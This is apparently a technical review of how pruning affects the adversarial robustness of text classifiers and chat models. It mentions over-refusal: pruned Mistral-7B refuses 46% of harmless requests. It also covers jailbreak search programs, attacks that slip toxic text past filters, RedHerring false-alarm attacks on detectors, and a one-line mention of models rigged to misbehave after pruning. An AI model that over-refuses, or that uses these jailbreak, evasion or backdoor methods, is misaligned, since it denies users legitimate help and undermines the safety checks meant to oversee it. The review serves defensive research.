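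The texts on which the pruned and unpruned models disagree tend to be longer and to contain more difficult words, and many are among the examples that most influence what the model learns in training. In one of the paper's examples, though, the pruned model is right and the unpruned one is wrong. Nobody attacked these models, and the number of disagreements doesn't show which would be easier to fool. It does show that a pruned classifier may behave noticeably differently from the unpruned one even when their clean accuracy is nearly the same.

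### Removing "unsafe tickets" from a chat model

The usual attack on a chat model is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model's safety training should make it refuse to give. For jailbreaks, the attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that produce an unsafe answer.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, suggest that chat models contain sparse subnetworks responsible for unsafe answers and that pruning can remove them. They first collect a model's own answers to risky prompts, have a classifier called Llama Guard 4 label them safe or unsafe, and select 32 varied examples of each kind. They then score every weight on both sets, using a modified version of a pruning method called Wanda. It multiplies a weight's size by the strength of the signals that reach it, which takes no gradients and therefore relatively little memory. Si and colleagues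 count only the signals that occur while the model is writing its answer, and divide one score by the other:

$$I=\frac{|w|\,a_{\text{unsafe}}}{|w|\,a_{\text{safe}}+\varepsilon}$$

Here *w* is the weight, *a* is the strength of its incoming signal on each set of answers, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight's size is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it almost cancels out. If the signal has strength 6 during unsafe answers and 2 during safe ones, a weight of 0.02 and a weight of 0.9 both score about 3. The method is therefore very different from magnitude pruning, because it picks out connections whose incoming signal is stronger when the model gives unsafe answers.

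The program adds up the highest scores within each part of the network and removes 10% of the weights from a high-scoring part. It then rescores and repeats until 3% of the model's parameters are gone. The better of two versions follows several sequences of removals at once and keeps the ones that make unsafe answers less likely while doing the least damage to safe ones. On Mistral-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters, this took 41 minutes and required no fine-tuning.

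Pruning cut the share of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests from 22.8% to 1.17%. The next table gives the attack success rates of four programs that automatically search for jailbreaks, and two measures of the defence's drawbacks. The last column gives results for the unpruned model with a long prompt telling it to put safety before helpfulness.

| Mistral-7B | Original | Pruned | Safety prompt |
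|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.2% | 17.5% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 45.7% | 0.67% | 2.0% |
| PAIR | 54.0% | 21.8% | 8.3% |
| TAP | 51.2% | 13.5% | 4.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 22.7% | 46.0% | 59.7% |
| Answer quality (out of 10) | 8.07 | 7.13 | 7.33 |

After pruning, the model refused twice as many of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests, so some of its resistance to jailbreaks may come from a general readiness to refuse. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Llama 3 that had lost much of its safety training refused fewer harmless requests after pruning (24.3%, down from 43.0%), and PAIR's success rate still fell from 68.2% to 43.0%. For Mistral-7B, the safety prompt stopped more attacks than pruning did in three cases out of four, but it made the model refuse even more harmless requests and slowed each query.

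The pruned model's attack success rates may be too low, for two reasons. Si and colleagues name the original Mistral-7B as the target of the attacks and do not say whether they repeated the search against the pruned model. If they reused prompts that had worked on the original, an attack designed against the pruned model could succeed more often. Their scoring is also lenient. An answer counts as unsafe only if Llama Guard 4 flags it and it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The list includes the words "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful answer that calls the act illegal would count as safe.

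### The claim that pruning weakens refusal

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey of the risks of running language models on local devices. They reason that safety training is a small part of a model's training, so a pruning method that keeps the weights most important for general text may remove those behind refusals. Pruning would then damage refusals but leave fluent writing intact. This resembles the second expectation about BERT, with refusals in place of rarely used vocabulary.

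The argument is plausible, but the survey offers little evidence for it. Huang and colleagues' own experiments compare full-precision models with 4-bit versions, which store each weight less precisely but remove none, so they do not test pruning. Even these results are mixed, with resistance to jailbreaks rising from 90% to 100% in one model and falling from 90% to 80% in another.

Si and colleagues cite *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that pruning breaks up safety subnetworks. According to the survey, that work used Wanda to locate the regions of a model that are critical for safety. Deliberately looking for such weights is quite different from losing some of them by accident when compressing a model. The survey also claims that pruning makes harmful prompts harder for the model to recognise,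 citing *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024). That paper's subtitle includes the phrase "increasing jailbreak resistance", which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

The survey therefore gives a reason to test refusals after pruning, but little evidence that ordinary pruning generally weakens them. Someone can also prepare a model so that it behaves normally until a user prunes it, then misbehaves.

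### Switching off single attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, removed far less. They attacked toxic-comment classifiers, then zeroed the output of one attention head at a time to see which heads the attack depended on. Their white-box attack uses the classifier's gradients to perturb the embeddings, then replaces each perturbed embedding with that of a nearby real word.

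An attack on RoBERTa using Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments, produced 2,415 altered comments that fooled the model. Switching off one of its 144 attention heads raised accuracy on these comments from almost zero to about 70%. Switching off two raised it to 73.1%, compared with 69.0% for a simple form of adversarial training, and lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by only 0.6 points.

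Much of this large gain from removing two heads may come from the choice of comments. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments that Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked were toxic, so at least 1,832 of the 2,415 successful attacks must have made a harmless comment look toxic. They show that the head in question mainly detects toxicity. Switching it off therefore pushes the classifier towards the label "not toxic", which corrects those mistakes. A person trying to get abuse past a filter wants the opposite mistake, a toxic comment labelled harmless. Removing that one head cut clean accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3% when half of the test comments were toxic, and removing both heads cut it by 37 points when nine in ten were toxic.

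The classifiers trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, are a fairer test because about half of the attacked texts were toxic. On the stored attack examples, the RoBERTa classifier reached 29.8% with two heads switched off, 38.7% with adversarial training, and 58.9% with attacked examples added to its training data.

The result also held for a larger model. In Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, switching off one of 1,024 heads recovered 37.3 points on ToxiGen, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure the effect on clean accuracy. In all these tests they reused examples made against the intact classifier. The attack had exploited a particular head, so its examples would be expected to work less well without it. A live attack on the altered classifier might find another head to exploit, and a live attack did defeat back translation.

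Choosing which attention head to prune by its effect on ordinary inputs can reduce robustness. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-head toy transformer that has learned to spot a repeated word perfectly. Switching off either head does equal damage on ordinary inputs. A common pruning rule would remove the head with the smaller gradient, but that head keeps track of the repeated word when the input changes slightly. Removing it lowers accuracy on perturbed inputs, while removing the other does not.

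Their method can detect this in advance by calculating limits on how much attention a head could give to each word under any small perturbation. It is more precise because it uses the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the limits are 0.5 to 0.7 for the first word, 0.3 to 0.5 for the second and 0.2 to 0.4 for the third. Taken separately, these limits allow the first and second words to tie at 0.5. But the first word gets at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second can get at most 0.3 and the first must stay ahead.

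The guarantee currently covers only tiny changes. On the pre-trained models that Zhang and colleagues examined, typical perturbations were 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the guarantee would not cover replacing even one word with a synonym.

### Why the results differ

The amount removed explains little of pruning's effect. Si and colleagues also tried removing 3% of Mistral-7B's parameters in a single pass, spread evenly over the network. Unsafe answers fell only to 11.2%, and answer quality dropped from 8.07 to 2.70. Removing the same 3% step by step from selected parts reduced unsafe answers to 1.17% and kept quality at 7.13. Among the BERT studies, Du and colleagues saw harm at 20% sparsity, while Liu and colleagues saw none at 70%. There does seem to be an upper limit, since BERT did badly in both studies that tested 90% sparsity.

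Studies seem to disagree about whether pruning helps partly because they measured different kinds of robustness. Fixed challenge sets, stored attack examples and live searches for jailbreaks test different things, and a model can improve on one without improving on the others. But this cannot explain why two studies reached different results on HANS, or why two ways of removing 3% of Mistral-7B had such different effects.

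The most important difference is probably what the pruning score measures, together with the loss used in training. Weight size and ordinary gradients estimate how much a component matters on ordinary inputs, so they can underrate components that matter only on unusual ones. Pruning by those scores can therefore damage robustness without anyone noticing, as happened in the work of Du and colleagues and in the toy transformer. The clearest improvements came when researchers chose what to remove by its effect on the behaviour they wanted to change, such as reliance on shortcuts or unsafe answers. Such a score still has to represent the right threat. The heads that Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off were a good choice for handling harmless comments that an attack had made look toxic, but a poor one for catching abuse.

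## Attack detection with neuron pruning

A pruned classifier may resist one kind of attack but fail against another. DisPAT, which Ke, Wang, Ye and Fu presented at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2022, uses a discriminator to screen each text for character-level attacks before a classifier with some of its neurons removed decides the label. The discriminator learns to recognise adversarial text that a generator produces at several levels. The paper's abstract describes this design but does not give enough detail to judge its results.

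If someone submits the film review with "contr1ved" and "totaly" in it, the discriminator should flag the misspellings. The system could then reject the review, pass it to a person or try to repair it, and the choice matters a lot to people who just type badly. The version with "engineered circumstances" contains no misspellings, so the discriminator probably wouldn't flag it. The pruned classifier would then have to classify the review as negative using its remaining neurons.

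### Scoring neurons by saliency

The direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to switch it off and see how the loss changes. BERT-base has 36,864 neurons in the feed-forward parts of its layers, so testing each one would take 36,864 runs through the data. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived a much cheaper estimate for image networks. Let *a* be a neuron's activation, the number it outputs for a given input, and *L(a)* the loss with everything else held fixed. A Taylor expansion gives the loss with the neuron switched off:

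$$L(0)=L(a)-a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}+\frac{a^2}{2}\,L''(\xi)$$

The last term depends on the curvature of the loss, *L″*, at some point ξ between 0 and *a*. Dropping that term leaves the saliency:

$$|L(0)-L(a)|\approx\left|a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|$$

One forward and one backward pass give both factors for every neuron. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) calls the product of these factors "actgrad".

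A neuron with activation 2.0 and gradient 0.01 scores 0.02, while one with activation 0.3 and gradient −0.5 scores 0.15. The second neuron matters more, but pruning by activation alone would remove it first because it is less active.

The score doesn't show whether removing a neuron would raise or lower the loss. Switching off the neuron with gradient −0.5 would raise the loss by about 0.15. If its gradient were +0.5, switching it off would lower the loss by the same amount, but its score would still be 0.15 and it would stay in the network. Molchanov and colleagues preferred absolute values because these gave better accuracy in their tests. The choice is less obvious for robustness. If some neurons do harm under attack, which is one of the two expectations about pruning, then pruning by absolute score would keep the most harmful ones.

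The missing curvature term can also change the ranking. If the curvature is 0.1 for both neurons in the example, the term adds 0.2 for the active neuron and only 0.0045 for the other. Removing the active neuron would then raise the loss by 0.18, and removing the other would raise it by about 0.155, which reverses their order. Molchanov and colleagues drop the term mainly because it takes a lot of computation. They add that ReLU, an activation function common in image networks, tends to keep it small. BERT uses a smoother function called GELU, so that reason applies less clearly to text classifiers. The estimate seems to work well on images. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found that first-order scores agreed closely with the ranking from actually removing neurons from ResNet-18, an image classifier.

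An older objection to the first-order term is that the average gradient is close to zero once training has finished. Earlier pruning methods therefore ignored this term and used the curvature. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls it odd to rely on the first-order term for this reason. Molchanov and colleagues reply that the average hides large individual values. If a neuron's product is +0.15 on one text and −0.15 on another, the average is zero, but the average of the absolute values is 0.15. The program must therefore take the absolute value for each text before averaging.

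### Clean and attacked texts give different scores

With two classes and cross-entropy loss, a neuron's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. For a clean review with *p* at 98%, this factor is 0.02. If an attack lowers *p* to 10%, the factor rises to 0.90, 45 times as large.

That increase alone would not change the ranking of neurons on a single text, because it multiplies every neuron's score equally. But when the program averages over many texts, one attacked review counts as much as 45 clean ones if the neurons otherwise behave alike. A few attacked texts in the sample could therefore largely determine which neurons get pruned.

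The saliency ranking of neurons for a single text can also change after an attack, because the new words activate different neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to "contrived". If an attacker replaces that word with "engineered", the neuron's activation and saliency both fall to zero. Another neuron may respond to general disapproval. It adds little to the first neuron's evidence on the original review, but may be the main support for the correct label on the altered one. Pruning based only on clean text could therefore remove the second neuron, while using only attacked text could remove the first, which is still needed to classify ordinary reviews.

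Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (*Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, 2024) measure how sensitive each layer of an image network is to adversarial perturbations and use these measurements to guide pruning.

### MPAT: several levels of attack without pruning

DisPAT trains on generated attacks as well as pruning its classifier, so any gain could come from the attacks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*, show how much such training can do without pruning. They alter each training text in two stages:

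1. **Paraphrase.** A parser divides the sentence into nested phrases, and a paraphrasing model rewrites them one at a time. In the paper's example, "This movie make me feel good" becomes "This film make me feel good". The program discards versions that a language model finds less fluent than the original.
2. **Replace words.** It then swaps 35% of the words for random synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database.

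The classifier trains on one randomly chosen altered version of each text instead of the original, with a small perturbation added to the embeddings over three gradient steps. To push the classifier to represent the original and altered texts in the same way, an extra term in the loss penalises the squared distance between their final-layer activations.

The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack. PWWS is another word-substitution attack.

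| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Embedding perturbation only | SAFER | MPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | PWWS | 59.4% | 69.3% | 74.2% | 84.9% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 43.7% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.2% | 34.7% | 26.5% | 79.6% |
| AG News | PWWS | 71.8% | 83.1% | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 62.6% | 85.3% | 90.1% | 88.1% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 25.8% | 61.7% | 40.1% | 81.5% |

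MPAT also slightly raised clean accuracy, from 91.7% to 92.3% on IMDB and from 91.0% to 91.3% on AG News. The PWWS results probably overstate its robustness, because PWWS and MPAT's training both take synonyms from WordNet. BERT-Attack does not use WordNet, yet MPAT's largest gains were against that attack.

Small differences in these results are not very reliable because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The accuracies for MPAT under BERT-Attack on IMDB imply an attack success rate of about 14%, but the paper reports 24.5%. It also gives PWWS's success rate against MPAT on IMDB as 11.7% in one place and 17.0% in another.

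Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of MPAT separately against the PWWS attack. On IMDB, training BERT on paraphrases alone raised accuracy under attack by only a point, to 60.4%. Synonyms alone raised it to 72.1%. Synonyms and embedding perturbations together reached 78.6%, and adding paraphrases brought this to 83.9%. Paraphrases seem to help mostly when combined with the other changes. It is unknown whether they help against an attacker who paraphrases, because all three attacks substitute words.

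MPAT's failures show why a separate detector might be useful. In a news item about a US election debate, PWWS changed "US" to "uracil" and replaced a candidate's first name with an insult, after which the defended classifier got the topic wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier cannot reject such a text and has to give it a label.

### How well can a detector screen text?

An earlier system called DISP put a detector in front of an unmodified BERT classifier. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, trained a second BERT to mark each word as altered or unaltered. For each word marked as altered, another model estimates an embedding that would fit the context, and DISP replaces the word with the real word nearest to that embedding.

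In the table below, precision is the share of marked words that an attacker had altered, and recall is the share of altered words that the detector marked.

| Alteration | SST-2 precision | SST-2 recall | IMDB precision | IMDB recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | 97.3% | 88.7% | 91.5% | 50.7% |
| Missing letter | 90.7% | 87.6% | 81.8% | 48.9% |
| Swapped letters | 95.5% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 50.0% |
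| Random word | 84.1% | 65.0% | 52.3% | 38.8% |
| Similar word | 48.3% | 55.2% | 20.2% | 20.6% |

These results support DisPAT's decision to screen for character-level attacks and leave other attacks to the classifier. Misspellings are easier to spot than well-chosen substitute words. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which presents a detection method, also found that character-level attacks need different detection strategies from word-level ones. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022) gives another reason to handle them separately, reporting that some character-level attacks still defeat classifiers retrained on adversarial text. However, DISP missed about half of the misspellings in IMDB's long reviews.

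Any altered text that the discriminator misses goes to the classifier. If the classifier's pruning works against word substitutions, it may offer little protection against typos. The attacks on DISP were also fairly weak, because Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each text and chose one that changed the classifier's answer, without searching for one that would also escape the detector.

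DisPAT's discriminator learns from generated attacks, but an attacker may use different ones. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *RTD-Guard* that detectors trained on known attacks often do poorly on new ones. Their method needs no attack examples. It uses a model pre-trained to recognise words that another model has swapped into a text. RTD-Guard hides the most suspicious words and measures how far the classifier's confidence in its original answer moves. The score is the square of this change, so a fall from 62% to 15% gives about 0.22, while a fall from 97% to 93% gives only 0.0016. RTD-Guard flags texts that score above a threshold.

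Zhu and colleagues also explain why a detector cannot just copy TextFooler's method of ranking words. TextFooler looks for words that support the correct label. The detector receives the text after the attack, when the classifier already gives the wrong label, and has no record of the correct one. Ranking words by their effect on the current label can therefore pick out the wrong words. They report that RTD-Guard beat earlier detectors on four word-level attacks. They assume that the attacker can query the classifier, but do not mention querying the detector.

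### Honest typos and deliberate false alarms

A character-level screen also has to tolerate ordinary mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested a spelling corrector that caught 94% of the words with an extra letter in IMDB reviews, but only about 4% of the words it changed had been attacked. The rest presumably included names, slang and accidental typos.

False alarms do little harm if the system repairs words well. DISP left clean accuracy unchanged at 92.3% on SST-2 and lowered it from 94.3% to 93.8% on IMDB. Rejecting every flagged text would be much harsher. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest texts. Its accuracy would be 92.5% on a test set that is half attacks. But if only 100 of 10,000 texts on a website are attacks, it would flag 90 of them and 495 honest texts, so about 85% of the rejected texts would be honest.

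Attackers can cause false alarms on purpose. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a program that finds the word a classifier depends on most, then tries inserting words suggested by BERT beside it until one sets off the detector but leaves the classifier's answer correct. Moderators who check the alerts then see correct labels, and may stop using the detector because it seems faulty.

FGWS, one of the detectors Rusert attacks, replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence drops by more than 5 percentage points. With a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB, it wrongly flagged about 8% of unaltered reviews and 78% of those altered by RedHerring. The classifier's accuracy rose from 95.1% to 98.9%. Across the three detectors, detection accuracy fell by an average of 20 to 71 points, depending on the dataset. Checking the classifier's confidence recovered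 much of the loss, raising detection accuracy to as much as 80%.

All three detectors measure how the classifier reacts to changes in the text, so a discriminator that takes the text itself as input might respond differently. Rusert also considered character changes too obvious for this attack, since a moderator who saw them would believe the alarm. But someone who only wanted to overload the moderators could use typos to trigger a character-level screen.

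### Separating the detector's gain from the pruning's

The DISP experiments show how researchers can measure detection and repair separately. On SST-2, the attacks reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.3% to 63.5%, and DISP restored it to 80.8%. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the words that the discriminator had marked with the true originals, accuracy reached 84.3%. Better repairs could therefore have added at most 3.5 points. The remaining 8-point loss came from altered words that the discriminator had missed.

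The equivalent test for DisPAT needs four versions of the system: with both the discriminator and pruning, with each alone, and with neither. The unpruned classifier should be trained on the same generated attacks as the pruned one, for the same number of steps. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of pruning could come from extra training, or from adversarial examples that help an unpruned model just as much.

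A score for the whole system can hide pruning's effect. Suppose the discriminator stops 80% of attacked texts and the classifier mislabels 40% of the rest, so 8% of attacks succeed. If pruning reduced the classifier's error rate on those texts from 40% to 30%, the attack success rate would fall only to 6%. A discriminator that stopped 90% of attacked texts would reduce it to 4% without pruning.

The attacks should also run live against the discriminator and classifier together. The results need to include how many legitimate texts the discriminator blocks, particularly those with typos, because a discriminator that rejected everything would bring the attack success rate to zero.

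## Learning a pruning mask under an adversarial loss

Saliency-based pruning scores each neuron once, after the network has finished training. Zheng and colleagues instead train the pruning mask itself, adjusting it until BERT makes fewer mistakes on perturbed text. They call the remaining subnetwork a robust ticket.

The *robust lottery ticket hypothesis* is that a pre-trained language model contains subnetworks which, when trained on their own from their pre-trained weights, match the full model's accuracy on ordinary text and resist attacks better. BERT-base has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings, so it has 2<sup>85,000,000</sup> possible masks. It would be surprising if none of them gave a more robust classifier, but finding one is hard.

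### The procedure

1. **Fine-tune.** The program fine-tunes BERT-base on the task in the ordinary way, with three passes through the training data.
2. **Freeze the weights and add gates.** It stops updating the weights and attaches a gate to each one in the attention heads and feed-forward layers. A gate of 1 leaves its weight alone and a gate of 0 removes it.
3. **Train the gates.** For 20 passes through the data, it perturbs the embeddings of each text to raise the loss, then adjusts the gates to lower the loss on the perturbed text.
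4. **Prune.** It ranks the weights by their gates and removes the lowest until the network reaches the chosen sparsity.
5. **Reset.** It returns every surviving weight to the value it had after pre-training.
6. **Fine-tune again.** It trains the ticket for three passes on unaltered text, while the removed weights stay at zero.

The program uses adversarial perturbations only in step 3, where it runs FreeLB with five gradient steps. Each text therefore goes forward and backward through the network about 100 times during the search, compared with three in ordinary fine-tuning.

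Step 5 is a little odd, because the gates were fitted to the fine-tuned weights and now apply to the pre-trained ones. It probably works because fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly.

### Gates that training can adjust

Gradient descent can't directly train a gate that can only be 0 or 1, because the loss jumps when the gate flips and is flat otherwise. One workaround, the straight-through estimator, computes gradients as if the jump were not there. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, object that this biases the gradients. They propose random gates that can take any value from 0 to 1 but are often exactly 0 or 1.

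Zheng and colleagues adopt these gates. Each has a trainable number, log α. At every training step the program draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes the gate *m*:

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\Big)\right),\qquad m=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\big)$$

The sigmoid σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The temperature β controls how strongly the values of *s* cluster near 0 and 1. The second formula stretches the range of *s* to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so any *s* below 1/12 gives a gate of exactly 0 and any *s* above 11/12 gives exactly 1. The resulting distribution of *m* is called the *hard concrete distribution*.

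Zheng and colleagues do not state their β, but *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks with Budget-Aware Regularization* (2018) uses 2/3, following Louizos and colleagues. With β = 2/3 and log α = 0, drawing *u* = 0.9 gives *s* = 0.964, which stretches to 1.057, so the gate is 1. Drawing 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5, and drawing 0.1 gives a gate of 0. About a sixth of all draws give a gate of exactly 0, and another sixth give exactly 1.

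To encourage sparsity, the method penalises the probability that a gate is not zero, averaged over all *n* gates:

$$R(m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(\log\alpha_i+\beta\log 11\big)$$

The 11 is 1.1 divided by 0.1, both taken from the stretched range. After training, the gate is no longer random and equals min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1)), where *s* is the sigmoid of log α.

| log α | Chance of a non-zero gate in training (β = 2/3) | *s* after training | 1.2*s* − 0.1 | Final gate |
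|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20% | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 |
| 0 | 83% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.953 | 1.043 | 1 |

A network with only these three gates would have a penalty of (0.20 + 0.83 + 0.99)/3, or about 0.67.

The program does not use the final gates to build the ticket. It sorts the weights by log α and cuts from the bottom, so a weight with a half-open gate either stays in full or goes entirely. One search can therefore produce tickets of any sparsity. (The paper describes α as the average value of *s*. At low temperatures the average is really α/(1 + α), but both put the weights in the same order.)

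### The full objective

Zheng and colleagues combine the penalty with the worst-case loss from adversarial training:

$$\min_{m}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;\,m\odot\theta),\,y\big)\Big]+\lambda R(m)$$

Ordinary adversarial training changes the weights θ to lower this loss, but here θ stays fixed and only the mask changes. The constant λ sets how much sparsity counts. It was 0.5 for the three main datasets. The search converged for every value tried between 0.1 and 1, and larger values closed more gates. On SST-2, more than 90% of the gates ended up very close to 0 or 1.

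The formula limits the perturbation δ to length ε, but the experiments did not enforce a limit. The perturbation's length still could not exceed 0.20, because it started at no more than 0.05 and grew by at most 0.03 in each of five steps.

The gradient for a gate shows what the search can do that a saliency score cannot. If *w* = *m*θ is the weight that the network actually uses, then for a partly open gate

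$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}=\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This has the same form as a neuron's saliency, but it keeps its sign. Suppose a weight *w* is 0.2 and the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to *w* is +0.5. The product is +0.1, so closing the gate lowers the loss, and training closes it. If the gradient is −0.5, training opens the gate unless the sparsity penalty outweighs the benefit. Pruning by absolute saliency would treat both cases the same way.

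### Results

The next table compares the robust ticket with ordinary fine-tuning and four alternatives. InfoBERT is a defence designed to filter out information the classifier does not need. An ordinary ticket comes from magnitude pruning. A random ticket has the same share of weights removed from each layer as the robust ticket, but the weights are chosen at random. All three tickets have a sparsity of 20% on IMDB, 40% on AG News and 30% on SST-2.

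| Dataset | Method | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Fine-tuning | 94.1% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 25.8% |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 94.8% | 27.2% | 22.6% | 36.0% |
| IMDB | InfoBERT | 95.2% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 43.6% |
| IMDB | Ordinary ticket | 94.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 16.0% |
| IMDB | Random ticket | 93.1% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| IMDB | **Robust ticket** | 93.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% | 57.6% |
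| AG News | Fine-tuning | 94.7% | 14.9% | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| AG News | FreeLB | 95.2% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 51.7% |
| AG News | InfoBERT | 94.4% | 25.1% | 11.1% | 47.9% |
| AG News | Ordinary ticket | 93.7% | 11.0% | 2.5% | 36.8% |
| AG News | Random ticket | 94.0% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 27.5% |
| AG News | **Robust ticket** | 94.9% | 28.5% | 12.1% | 53.4% |
| SST-2 | Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 29.4% |
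| SST-2 | FreeLB | 91.6% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 42.4% |
| SST-2 | InfoBERT | 92.1% | 18.3% | 14.4% | 40.3% |
| SST-2 | Ordinary ticket | 92.1% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| SST-2 | Random ticket | 83.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 16.5% |
| SST-2 | **Robust ticket** | 90.9% | 26.7% | 17.9% | 42.1% |

On IMDB the robust ticket kept 55.6% accuracy under TextFooler, more than four times fine-tuned BERT's accuracy and twice FreeLB's. On AG News it beat FreeLB by only 4.2 points under TextFooler and by less than two points under the other attacks. On SST-2 it led clearly under the two word-substitution attacks, but FreeLB was slightly ahead under TextBugger.

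The ordinary tickets did worse than fine-tuned BERT in all nine comparisons, so pruning by weight size made these classifiers easier to attack. On IMDB, removing a random fifth of the weights to make the random ticket lowered clean accuracy by one point but cut accuracy under TextBugger from 25.8% to 8.4%. The random ticket lost as many weights from each layer as the robust ticket did, so the difference between their results must come from which weights were removed.

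The gains on three other tasks were also uneven. On QQP the robust ticket scored 47.2% under TextFooler, compared with 34.4% for InfoBERT and 27.4% for FreeLB. On MNLI it scored 18.4%, compared with 11.0% for FreeLB. On QNLI, in which the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question, it scored 17.0%, barely above InfoBERT's 16.4%.

In later runs, the ticket kept its lead only on IMDB. When Xi and colleagues re-ran the method, the ticket scored 58.6% on IMDB under TextFooler, ahead of InfoBERT's 49.6%, but fell slightly behind PGD training on AG News and FreeLB on SST-2 (28.6% to 29.4%). In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report 71.0% for the ticket on IMDB and 36.0% for InfoBERT. Their ticket results for AG News and SST-2 match those of Xi and colleagues down to the number of queries, so both sets probably come from the same run. Overlapping teams wrote all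 three papers, so these are not independent replications.

### Taking the method apart

Zheng and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing or replacing them. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Version | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 12.2% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Robust ticket | 55.6% | 28.5% | 26.7% |
| Mask learned without the adversarial loss | 5.4% | 8.8% | 3.5% |
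| Magnitude pruning instead of a learned mask | 15.1% | 16.1% | 6.2% |
| Ticket's mask, but random starting weights | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Nothing removed, but the weights outside the ticket start at random values | 13.4% | 21.8% | 15.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned for ten passes instead of three | 18.6% | 24.6% | 27.5% |

Without the adversarial loss, the learned mask was worse than no mask on every dataset. On IMDB, accuracy under attack fell from 55.6% to 5.4%, although clean accuracy was still 93.4%. The gates alone therefore don't produce robustness. A mask trained only to classify ordinary text well seems to discard weights that matter under attack, much as magnitude pruning does.

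Replacing the learned mask with magnitude pruning also removed most of the benefit. The resulting tickets were only one to three points more robust than fine-tuned BERT, which supports the decision not to prune by weight magnitude.

The search can be guided by a signal other than perturbed embeddings, as long as it represents the behaviour the developer wants to remove. Si and colleagues found their "unsafe tickets" without adversarial training. Their method also worked on models larger than Mistral-7B, cutting the share of unsafe answers from 24.2% to 4.3% in a 12-billion-parameter model and from 15.8% to 3.8% in a 23-billion-parameter one.

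### Structure or starting weights?

The ticket's robustness could come from its mask or from its starting values. The last three rows of the table give the results of an attempt to separate the two effects.

To remove the effect of the starting values, Zheng and colleagues kept the ticket's mask but gave the surviving weights random values before fine-tuning. Accuracy under attack fell almost to zero. To remove the effect of the structure, they used the full network, starting the ticket's weights from their pre-trained values and the others from random ones. These networks did worse than the ticket but better than fine-tuned BERT.

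They conclude that the starting values seem to matter more than the structure, though both matter. However, the first test is more severe than the second. It erases everything BERT learned in pre-training, and clean accuracy on IMDB drops from 93.7% to 87.9%. The second replaces only 20% to 40% of the weights. A network without any pre-training would probably be fragile under every mask, so the first test shows that the ticket needs pre-training but gives little evidence of how much the mask contributes.

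The second test is more useful because it shows how much of the gain comes from discarding certain pre-trained values rather than from removing the connections. On AG News, the ticket was 13.6 points more robust than fine-tuned BERT, and replacing the values alone gave 6.9 of those points. On SST-2, replacing the values gave 10.7 of the 21.7 points gained. About half the gain on these two datasets therefore did not require a smaller network. On IMDB, replacing the values gave only 1.2 of 43.4 points, so nearly all of the largest gain in the paper depended on removing the connections.

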